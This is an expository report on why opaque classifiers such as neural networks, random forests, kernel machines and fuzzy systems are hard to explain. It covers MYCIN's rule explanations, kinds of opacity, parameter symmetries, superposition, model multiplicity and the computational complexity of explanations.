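# Why opaque classifiers resist explanation, and what their operators can be told

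## Classifiers, operators and what counts as an explanation

A classifier assigns an input to one of two or more classes. It may label an X-ray as showing a tumour or no tumour, or a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay. Banks, hospitals and courts use classifiers, and many of the most accurate ones are opaque, meaning that a person can read every number inside them and still be unable to explain what they do. Much of the difficulty falls on the operator, the person who receives the output and must decide what to do with it. A doctor, for example, is still responsible for the treatment when she acts on a diagnosis she cannot explain.

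In mathematical terms a classifier is a function of two things, an input *x* and a set of parameters *θ*, and it returns one score for each class:

*f*(*x*, *θ*) = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ)

The output is usually the class with the highest score, sometimes with the score attached. The parameters *θ* are the numbers that come from training or search rather than a person's choice. In use, the input *x* changes with every case while *θ* stays fixed, so *θ* holds whatever the system has learned from its training data. An engineer can often write down the form of the function *f* in about a page. *θ* may contain a few dozen values or many billions.

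### Where the parameters come from

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The weights, or parameters, start at random values. The training algorithm measures how far the network's scores for an example are from the known answer. It then uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training ends when the error stops falling, after perhaps millions of these shifts.

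A large statistical model starts from a formula that a statistician has picked. In logistic regression, a standard choice, every input variable has a coefficient, the score is the sum of the inputs times their coefficients, and a fitting procedure finds the coefficients under which the observed outcomes would have been most probable. Five coefficients are easy to read. Fifty thousand are not, especially when many of them belong to variables that rise and fall together. Other statistical models add up the votes of several hundred decision trees, each one a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that the fitting procedure has drawn up from data. (A neural network is strictly a statistical model too. The separate name is mostly habit.)

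Fuzzy systems use rules written in words, such as "if the temperature is high and the pressure is falling, the fault is severe". A membership function defines "high" with a curve that gives each temperature a score between 0 and 1, so 80 degrees might score 0.3 and 95 degrees 0.9. An engineer can draw these curves by hand. In a learned fuzzy system, a training procedure adjusts the curves, and often chooses the rules too, until the outputs fit the data.

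A genetic algorithm is a search method, not a classifier. It starts with a large pool of candidates, scores each on the task, keeps the best, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and repeats this over many generations. The candidates can be sets of network weights, fuzzy rules or circuit designs. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) uses the example of genetic programming, where the candidates are whole computer programs and the winner is often so long and unintuitive that people struggle to understand it. Any programmer can follow the search itself, so the phrase "an opaque genetic algorithm" is imprecise. The result of the search may be opaque, but a rule four lines long need not be.

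All these procedures reward accuracy on the data, but they don't require a parameter to represent anything a person could name. Systems whose working parts lack such meanings are called subsymbolic.

### MYCIN and the rules behind its advice

The expert systems of the 1970s, by contrast, applied rules that specialists had supplied. A group at Stanford University built the best-known one, MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. One of its rules was roughly as follows: if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. Doctors already use every term in this rule.

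This made one kind of explanation easy to produce. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that grew out of a 1977 paper, describes how it worked. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence. It also kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried. If a doctor typed WHY when prompted to say whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, MYCIN displayed the goal that the answer would serve (finding the organism's category), the facts already established, and the rule that would apply next. A second WHY moved one step up the tree, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moved down, to the grounds for a fact, which were sometimes just that the doctor had entered it earlier in the session.

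William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, later told a panel on human factors that explanation was "an obvious design requirement" in expert-system projects of that decade, and that the MYCIN team used its explanation facility every day to refine its medical models (Clancey, 2019). He was recalling events from forty years earlier, but the design papers support his account. Scott and colleagues list nine kinds of question that an explanation facility should handle.

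The same chapter adds the condition, though, that printing the rules is enough *if* they adequately show why the program acted. Clancey found that they often did not when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His standard example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, which he discusses at length in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, revised from a 1983 article. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A student who typed WHY would have got back the same rule they did not understand.

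The program's explanations had other, odder gaps. If someone asked why it had considered bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis, the true answer could be that a programmer had entered the rules in that order. Some rules checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, only because the people who wrote the rules assumed that children are not alcoholics. Nothing indicated that the age check had no bearing on the disease.

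The experts did not always know the missing reasons either. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey also reports a case that shows the risk of judging an explanation by how satisfying it is. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that account, but it remained a useful way to remember a sound rule.

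### What people ask for, and who asks

MYCIN's trouble with tetracycline came from treating requests that need different answers as if they were the same. A person who asks how the system works needs a general account of its method. If she asks why it gave a particular output, she needs to know what in that case made the difference. If she asks why she should believe the output, she needs a reason to think it is correct.

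Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. An engineer may know exactly how a network learns and still not know why it rejected a particular applicant. A rule trace fully explains why a system produced an output, but it doesn't show that the rules are correct. MYCIN would have printed a mistaken rule in the same format as a good one. A long record of correct outputs on similar cases is a reason to believe the next one, even when nobody can say what produced it.

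The question of why anyone should believe a classifier's output tends to be overlooked when it is grouped with explanation, and some writers now treat it separately. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish whether a decision can be justified from whether anyone can explain the system behind it. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017) makes the practical point that predictions are of limited use to people who cannot justify their trust in them. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the worry about opacity to the human habit of explaining and justifying decisions. On that view, the aim is for people to be able to account for the decisions they base on a machine's output, and the machine does not have to explain its own reasoning.

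Which request matters most depends on who is asking. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles around a machine-learning system, of which the developer, the operator and the person judged are the most relevant here. Developers want to improve the system's performance, so they care about its internals. The person judged, such as a loan applicant, wants to know the reasons for the decision so that she can contest it or do better next time. This can put her in conflict with the lender, who may fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well.

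Tomsett and colleagues divide the operator's position into two roles, an "operator" who handles the system and an "executor" who makes the decision. Their examples show that these roles are hard to separate. At a bank, junior staff read the output, but senior staff have already decided what follows from it; in a bail hearing, the judge may do both; for medical advice, the researchers could not agree whether the doctor or the patient was the executor. This report uses "operator" for both roles. Their more useful suggestion is that knowing a system's internals will probably be of little help to someone who only makes decisions based on its output. They reached this by thinking through scenarios rather than observing people at work, so it is a hypothesis, though a plausible one.

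### Kinds of opacity

The most widely used classification of opacity, published by Jenna Burrell in 2016, sorts it by cause. A company or state may keep the system secret, or the person looking at it may lack the training to read it. Even an expert with full access may be unable to follow the mathematics because of its scale and style. Disclosure solves the first problem and education the second, but neither does much about the third. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about military use, similarly distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, to users without the right skills, from systems that are opaque in principle, to everyone.

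Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and divides the opacity that troubles even skilled people with full access into three kinds, according to what they fail to know. The first concerns the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. Large climate models are often opaque in this way because programmers have patched them for years with local fixes that have no theoretical motivation. The second concerns the implementation, or how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not noticed. The third concerns a particular run of the program, on specific hardware and with specific data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the instruments of a balloon-borne telescope, which no one could discover by reading the code.

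Someone can have one kind of knowledge about a classifier without having the others. For example, a person who has the weights of a small neural network can trace its response to a new image unit by unit and predict the class it will assign, yet still not know why the calculation succeeds. Creel adds a complication peculiar to machine learning: these systems involve two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. Textbooks explain the training algorithm, but when people complain of a black box, they usually mean the algorithm it produces.

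Philosophers disagree about whether opacity is a property of the system. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats it as one, calling opacity "intrinsic to the mathematical and representational complexity of these systems". Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, call this the received view and argue against it with examples. Neuroscientists who study vision regard deep neural networks as *more* transparent than rule-based models, because a network shows how brain-like parts could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease will find a network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. Facchini and Termine think Burrell and Creel both focus too much on a system's internal workings. This criticism is fair where it concerns purposes, though Burrell's category of lack of training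 is plainly about the person.

Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the most cited definition of opacity was relative to an agent from the start. Paul Humphreys wrote in 2009 that a process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's relevant elements, and *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Even essential opacity therefore depends on the agent, and in many cases there is no agreed standard for which elements are relevant.

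Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity neither arises from anyone's limitations nor responds to a change in them. He has a point, since it seems perverse to attribute opacity to a person's limitations if no amount of talent or training would let her follow a billion weights. But a relational definition of opacity involves both the system and the person, and is compatible with either being responsible. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a case that involves both, in which a system gives a different output for the same input after an update. The change is an objective fact about the system, and whether the operator can make sense of it depends on her time, her role and what she already knows.

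The relational reading is better for anyone concerned with operators, because it makes a classifier's opacity depend on who is trying to understand it and why. It helps little with the largest networks, whose parameters are so far beyond any reader's understanding that differences between readers matter little. But it applies even to MYCIN, the standard example of a transparent program. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that he came to think of a "glass box" as a relation between a design and the practices of a community. His own experience supported this view, since in 1975, when he was new to the project and to medicine, he understood every word of the tetracycline rule but could not see why it was correct.

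## Why learned parameters have no human meaning

Unlike MYCIN's rules, which were written in words, a learned classifier's parameters are numbers, so experts and newcomers alike have to start from those. How much they can learn from the numbers depends on the kind of classifier. Logistic regression is the best case because each of its parameters has a meaning, though it takes some care to state.

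### What a coefficient means, and what a hidden layer takes away

Suppose a bank fits a logistic regression to its records to predict which applicants will default on a loan. The odds of default are the probability that an applicant defaults divided by the probability that she does not. The model sets the logarithm of these odds equal to a weighted sum:

log(odds) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

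If *x*₁ is the number of payments missed last year and *w*₁ is 0.7, each further missed payment adds 0.7 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by *e*^0.7, or about 2. This effect is the same for every applicant, whatever her income or age, and a loan officer could explain it to a customer.

She would have to interpret the coefficient carefully, though, because it compares applicants who differ in missed payments but match on every other variable in the model, so adding or dropping a variable can change it. If missed payments and overdrafts tend to rise together, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.1 may fit the records barely better than 0.1 and 0.7, which leaves little reason to prefer either pair. The coefficient also doesn't predict what would happen if an applicant changed her habits, since it only describes a pattern among past customers.

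A neural network with one hidden layer puts a row of *m* units between the inputs and the score:

score = *b* + *a*₁σ(*z*₁) + … + *a*ₘσ(*z*ₘ), where *z*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ⱼₙ*x*ₙ

Here σ is the fixed function that each unit applies to its own sum. The effect of slightly raising *x*₁ is the sum of *a*ⱼ × *w*ⱼ₁ × σ′(*z*ⱼ) over all the units. The factor σ′(*z*ⱼ) is the slope of σ at the unit's current sum, which depends on every input. Missed payments therefore no longer have one effect on the score, and may count heavily against one applicant and slightly in favour of another.

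This flexibility is the reason for having a hidden layer at all. Imagine a plant with two valves that should be both open or both closed, and a classifier that must report a fault when exactly one is open. Write 1 for open and 0 for closed. Opening the second valve creates a fault if the first is closed and clears one if the first is open. A logistic regression has a single coefficient for the second valve, with a single sign, so it cannot do this job. Two hidden units can. They use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

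score = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

The score is 1 when exactly one valve is open and 0 otherwise. The second valve has a weight of −1 in one unit and +1 in the other, and neither number is "the effect of the second valve". In a network this small, anyone can still see that each unit detects when a particular valve is open alone. But a hidden layer removes the guarantee that parameters mean something, so one has to check case by case whether they do.

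### One function, billions of settings

Even where a unit does an identifiable job, nothing determines which unit will do it. Take a layer of 10 units that use tanh, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. If an engineer swaps two units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. The units can be arranged in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders. Because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), she can also reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a unit without changing the outputs. Each unit therefore has two equivalent versions, which multiplies the number of arrangements by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In total, 3,715,891,200 settings of the weights compute the same function. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) describes both kinds of copy for layers of any size.

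Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For tanh networks, mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that reordering and sign flips are the only ones, under known conditions. ReLU networks have infinitely many, since one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. They can also have less obvious symmetries. For example, a unit that never switches on can take a whole range of weights with no effect on the output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that if no layer is narrower than the input, a non-negligible share of the possible settings has none of these less obvious symmetries. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow even more freedom. In their attention layers, one can multiply a table of weights by any invertible matrix,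 which blends all the numbers in each row, and compensate for the change in another table.

The symmetries behind the 3.7 billion figure rule out a dictionary in which the 4,017th weight stands for the same thing in every network of a given design. But each unit could still have a specific function, wherever it sits. A unit that detects curved edges still detects them after someone moves it from third place to eighth, and reversing its sign only turns "curve present" into "curve absent".

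A more troubling result concerns networks with more units than they need. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied a method, also used on brains, that records how a network's hidden units respond to a set of inputs and compares which inputs produce similar responses. They proved that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function consists of adding, duplicating and rescaling units. An added unit can be active on every input and still contribute nothing to the output, because its outgoing weight is zero or because another unit cancels it, but recordings of the network will still include its activity.

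With enough such units, a ReLU network can show almost any pattern of similarity while still computing the same function. For ten test images, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the pattern arbitrarily close to a perfect match, or a perfect mismatch, with any chosen reference. Theiss and colleagues also showed that, among all the settings that compute the same function, those with the smallest total squared weights have no idle units and, under certain conditions, all show the same pattern. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the network toward this minimum, but the theorem applies only at the exact minimum, which training may not reach.

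### Features that share units

In image classifiers, people who cannot interpret single weights can sometimes interpret single units instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention units that respond only to curves in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but add that such units seem rare in large language models, where many units respond to several unrelated things. A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, and a representation is called distributed when each feature involves many units and each unit takes part in many features.

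A network can even represent more features than it has units, which is known as superposition. The smallest interesting case has three features in two units, and it can be worked by hand. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in a plane whose axes are the two units, and spread the arrows evenly, 120 degrees apart:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
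| Feature C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to the three features with 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The units in this example pass on sums, so their values can be negative. A value of −0.5 on unit 1 may mean that B is present at full strength, that C is, or that both are at half strength. Someone who studied unit 1 alone would find that it rises for one feature and falls for two others that may have nothing in common.

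The next layer can still recover all three features. To read A, it multiplies the two unit values by A's coordinates, adds the results and applies ReLU, and it does the same for B and C. If only B is present, at strength 1, the sums are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, the correct strengths. If A and B are both present at equal strength, both come out at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and both units are at zero, so no method can distinguish this from an empty input.

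*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses this example and also gives the general limit. The overlap between two arrows is their inner product, which is −0.5 for each pair here. For *d* arrows in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps, with each pair counted in both directions, must total at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For three arrows in two dimensions the minimum is 1.5, which the 120-degree arrangement meets exactly. Some interference is therefore unavoidable whenever features outnumber units.

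Whether the interference is worth tolerating depends on how often features occur together, so the same network design can produce units that each represent one feature or units that mix several. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass five features of unequal importance through two units. When the features were usually present, the network gave one unit to each of the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

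Networks can use shared units to calculate as well as to store information. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 units that had to apply the same simple function to 100 separate inputs. When training penalized large errors especially heavily, each input used 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs. When trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs well and ignored the other half.

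These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Mixed units also have other causes. If two features each have their own unit and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features with a strength of 0.71, although the features' directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. Random starting weights can also put several features on one unit, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Whatever the cause, the single unit is often the wrong thing to read, so tools such as sparse autoencoders look for directions across many units instead.

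### Forests and kernel machines

Some classifiers are opaque even though every part of them is readable. A random forest may contain 500 decision trees. The fitting procedure grows each tree from a random resample of the data and chooses the variable for each question from a few picked at random. The forest's output is the majority vote. Suppose an applicant's path through each tree has ten questions, such as whether she earns more than 31,400 a year, and 290 trees predict repayment while 210 predict default. A complete account of this output would list 5,000 questions and answers, all true and in plain language but too many for anyone to use.

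The account is hard to shorten. Removing any one tree leaves the outcome unchanged, so no single tree is the reason for it. Merging the trees into one gives the same outputs but can multiply the number of end points. Two trees with 100 end points each may need 10,000 when merged, and three may need a million. In practice many of the combinations never occur, which makes the merged tree smaller, but rarely small enough to fit on a page.

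A kernel machine is opaque in a different way, because its weights belong to past cases and not to variables. Its score for a new input *x* is

score = *b* + Σᵢ αᵢ *y*ᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*)

where *x*ᵢ is a training case, *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, αᵢ is the weight that training gave it, and *K* is a formula for how similar two cases are. Each term has a natural reading: this applicant resembles an earlier one who defaulted, and that counts against her by so much. Doctors and lawyers reason from earlier cases too. But a kernel machine may use thousands of them at once, and *K* usually combines all the variables into a single distance, so the formula gives no separate figure for income or age.

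How readable the machine is depends on *K*. If *K* multiplies the two cases' values variable by variable and adds up the results, the whole sum reduces to one coefficient for each variable, and the machine is as readable as a logistic regression. The nonlinear similarity formulas that let it handle problems like the two valves make it opaque. Superposition and the reordering of units play no part in this, so solving those problems would not make kernel machines easier to read.

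### Different models that fit equally well

Because of a network's symmetries, many parameter settings produce the same function. Quite different functions also often fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He gave the example of a linear regression on the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of them will usually come within one percent of the lowest error, each suggesting that a different set of variables matters.

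The two valves show the effect in miniature. This network also gives the right answer in all four cases:

score = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 × ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

Its first unit counts the open valves and its second corrects the count when both are open, whereas the earlier network compared one valve with the other. If both valves are half open, so that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 0.5, the earlier network outputs 0 (no fault) and this one outputs 1 (fault). The four training cases give no reason to prefer either answer.

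Training on its own can produce different solutions to the same problem. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on the XOR logic problem from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, all of them correct. The six fell into two families that computed different functions, and activity patterns in one family were almost uncorrelated with those in the other.

A correct explanation of one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to the next, even if the bank trained both on the same records and measured the same accuracy. One model may reject an applicant because of her debts, and its replacement may reject her because she recently changed jobs. Both reasons can accurately describe what the models did, and neither has to be the reason people like her default. The bank can't use accuracy to decide which model to believe, a problem known as underspecification. Breiman's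 regression shows that this problem affects readable models as much as opaque ones. But if many models are equally accurate, some of them may be simple, so it makes sense to look for a simple one before settling for a model nobody can read.

### Following the training instead

A person who cannot read the finished parameters might try to trace how training produced them. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that this is hard for reasons familiar from the study of weather and animal populations. They point to three features of training: it is sensitive to the initial weights, each weight's changes depend on the other weights, and the result is sensitive to the data.

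A formula that biologists use for population size, *x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), is sensitive to its starting point. Starting from 0.51, it gives about 0.53 after ten steps, and starting from 0.52 it gives about 0.996. The evidence cited here for networks is somewhat different, because it concerns the recipe for drawing the random initial weights rather than tiny differences between the weights. In one experiment, a change in the spread of the initial weights determined whether training succeeded. In another, on tanh networks, the choice of recipe changed the test error by as much as 12 percent. Researchers have few principles for predicting such effects and often find a good recipe by trial and error.

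The update rule shows that weights depend on one another. At each step the algorithm changes a weight *w* to *w* − ε × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and ε is a small step size. In the one-layer network above, the derivative for an incoming weight *w*ⱼ₁ includes the unit's outgoing weight *a*ⱼ and the slope σ′(*z*ⱼ), which depends on all the unit's other incoming weights. Each weight therefore changes in response to others that are also changing, so no one can describe one weight's history separately from the others'.

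Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which researchers altered a single training image too slightly for the eye to detect. After training on the altered image, the classifier changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. The researchers had designed the alteration to do damage, so the result does not show how much an ordinary blemish is likely to affect a classifier. The order of the training examples can also matter. In experiments on recognising shapes, a network's accuracy depended on whether it was trained on regular shapes, such as squares and circles, before more varied rectangles and ellipses, and on when the switch was made.

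Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, because the properties that cause it are essential to training. They are right that secrecy is not the cause, since an engineer can record and replay every step and still be unable to foresee the outcome without running the program. But a training process that is hard to follow can still produce a model that is easy to read. The error of a logistic regression normally has a single lowest point, so the search finds nearly the same coefficients wherever it starts, and anyone can read them without knowing how the search reached them. For someone who has to act on an output, the finished function matters more than its history, and the useful question is how much work it takes to get answers out of it.

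### How hard an explanation is to compute

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, put this question in mathematical form. They consider classifiers whose inputs are all yes or no and whose output is yes or no, and they define several things a person might ask about an output:

- **Smallest change.** Given an input and a number *k*, can one reverse the output by changing at most *k* of the input's values?
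- **Smallest sufficient reason.** Can one find at most *k* of the input's values that guarantee the output, whatever the remaining values are?
- **Checking a reason.** Does a proposed set of values really guarantee the output?
- **Counting completions.** If some values are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others lead to a yes?

A refused applicant would understand the smallest change that would have reversed the decision as advice on what to do differently, and a sufficient reason as a statement like "with this income and these debts, we would have refused anyone".

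The comparison covers three kinds of classifier. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold, much like logistic regression with a cut-off. A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which branches may rejoin but no path repeats a question. Decision trees are a special case. A multilayer network has hidden layers of ReLU units.

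A small perceptron is an easy case to explain. Suppose its four inputs have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, its threshold is 5, and the first three inputs are yes and the fourth is no. The total is 9, so the output is yes. We can find the smallest change that reverses the output by switching inputs from yes to no, starting with the largest weight. Switching the first input leaves a total of 5, which still gives yes, but switching the second as well leaves 2, which gives no. The smallest change therefore involves two inputs. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason for the output. The first input alone guarantees only 4 points, while the first two guarantee 7, which is enough whatever the other inputs are. Sorting and adding works for any number of inputs because each one contributes its own fixed amount.

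In a network with hidden layers, the contribution of one input depends on the others, so no ranking of the inputs is reliable and the obvious method is to try combinations. With 50 inputs, there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten of them to change. In the worst case, a much faster method is unlikely to exist. The proof relies mainly on the fact that ReLU units can imitate the basic operations of logic. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − *x*) is "not *x*", and ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) is "*x*₁ and *x*₂". A network can therefore represent any logical formula, so a fast method for explaining every network would also solve problems about formulas that computer scientists have long believed to have no fast solution.

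| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes the problem manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but all known methods for finding one can take impractically long. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample to the claim. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, since even checking a proposed answer is hard. #P-complete problems involve counting all the solutions,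 and most experts think they are the hardest of the four. These rankings assume that P ≠ NP or something similar.

The multilayer network does at least as badly as the other models in every row, which supports the common belief that networks are harder to interpret. More surprisingly, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a perceptron but NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, the textbook example of a readable model. Counting completions is easy for a decision tree and hard for a perceptron, although there is a fast way to approximate the count for a perceptron and probably none for a network. Which model is more interpretable depends on what a person wants to ask. Barceló and colleagues also show that, under a further unproved assumption and a limit on the length of the weights, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks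 of 6.

How hard a model is to explain also depends on whether the question concerns one output or the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers global sufficient reasons, which are sets of variables whose values settle the output for every possible input. For a perceptron, the simplest model in the table, checking a sufficient reason for a single output takes only some addition. A fast check for the global kind would also solve the subset-sum problem, an NP-complete problem that asks whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up exactly to a target.

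Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs have limits. The proofs describe the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to explain than networks built to contain awkward logical formulas. The researchers also use computing time as a proxy for interpretability, without claiming that the two are the same. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a perceptron with 50,000 inputs, but no loan officer could use a reason that lists 20,000 values.

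The proofs also concern exact answers, and approximate ones are often enough. Suppose a search finds three changes that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. Running the network once confirms that they work, and the advice is useful to the applicant even if nobody knows whether two changes would have been enough. A sufficient reason is harder to confirm, but one can test it on a sample. If 10,000 random ways of filling in the other values all leave the output unchanged, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would change it. An exact guarantee would have to cover every combination, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A bank that samples from real applicants excludes these cases, so the approximate answer may suit its purposes better.

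## Fuzzy classifiers and the limits of readable rules

A fuzzy classifier's rules are sentences in ordinary words, but an operator can understand every rule and still be wrong about why the system gave a particular output. The output also depends on how the system combines its rules and on the curves that define words like "high", and the operator usually sees neither.

### From measurements to a verdict

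A hospital monitor might use a patient's temperature and pulse to decide whether to raise an alarm. It first converts each measurement into degrees of membership in categories such as "medium" and "high". If the curve for "high" temperature climbs in a straight line from 0 at 37.5 °C to 1 at 39.5 °C, and the curve for "medium" falls from 1 to 0 over the same range, a reading of 38.7 °C is high to degree 0.6 and medium to degree 0.4. If the curve for "high" pulse also climbs in a straight line, from 0 at 80 beats a minute to 1 at 120, and "medium" falls to match, a pulse of 108 is high to degree 0.7 and medium to degree 0.3.

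The monitor then works out how strongly each rule applies, here by multiplying the memberships that the rule mentions:

| Conditions | Strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature high, pulse high | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | alarm |
| Temperature medium, pulse high | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | no alarm |
| Temperature high, pulse medium | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | no alarm |
| Temperature medium, pulse medium | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | no alarm |

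Finally, the classifier has to combine the four rules into one verdict. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. A single-winner system follows the strongest rule, so it raises the alarm. An additive system adds up the strengths on each side, gets 0.42 for an alarm and 0.58 against, and does not raise it. Both systems have the same rules and curves, so nobody could predict the difference from reading them.

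If the additive monitor displayed its strongest rule as the explanation, the operator would see a reason for an alarm next to a verdict of no alarm, and would probably realise that something was wrong. The mistake is harder to spot when the strongest rule agrees with the verdict. If the last rule in the table also called for an alarm, the additive monitor would raise one, by 0.54 to 0.46, and its strongest rule would look like a sufficient reason. But that rule has only 0.42 of the vote, so the alarm also needed the last rule, which is the weakest in the table. An explanation of an additive system has to give the rules on both sides and their weights to avoid misleading the operator.

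Even the word "and" can be ambiguous. Some systems multiply memberships, while others, such as the one Alonso and Magdalena (2010) describe in *HILK++*, take the lowest. Suppose one rule's two conditions both hold to degree 0.5, and another's hold to 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplication makes the second rule stronger (0.36 against 0.25), but taking the lowest makes the first stronger (0.5 against 0.4).

### Rules that end in equations

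The rules of a Mamdani fuzzy system end in words, such as "then the risk is severe". In a classifier, they end in the name of a class, so a rule can serve as an explanation with almost no extra work. *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule based classification systems* gives the example of a flower that a system classes as *Iris setosa* because its sepals and petals all have low measurements.

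The rules in a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system begin in the same way but end in an equation, such as "then risk = 8 × temperature + 0.5 × pulse − 270". The system averages the results of all the rules, giving stronger rules more weight. Casillas, Cordón and colleagues explain in *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling* that this form can fit data much more closely but obscures what each rule recommends.

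The rules' individual outputs also need not make sense, because training usually minimises the error of their average. On a risk scale from 0 to 100, one rule might give 200 and another −100. If both apply equally strongly, the output is a reasonable 50, but neither rule describes any possible patient. One remedy, reported by Casillas and colleagues, is to penalise each rule's own error during training as well as the error of the average. Each equation then has to describe the cases its rule covers, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

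### A short list of rules can still be complicated

With three terms for each input, two inputs allow nine rules, but ten inputs allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Where the curves of neighbouring terms overlap, a measurement can belong to two terms at once, so up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of those rules can apply to the same case. Suppose each of the ten measurements belongs to one term to degree 0.6 and to the next to degree 0.4. If the system multiplies memberships, its strongest rule has a strength of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The strengths of all the rules add up to 1, so even the strongest rule has only about 0.6 percent of the total weight in the verdict. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar note in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* that designers usually want at least one rule to apply with a strength above 0.5, because otherwise the rules are hard to use to justify a verdict.

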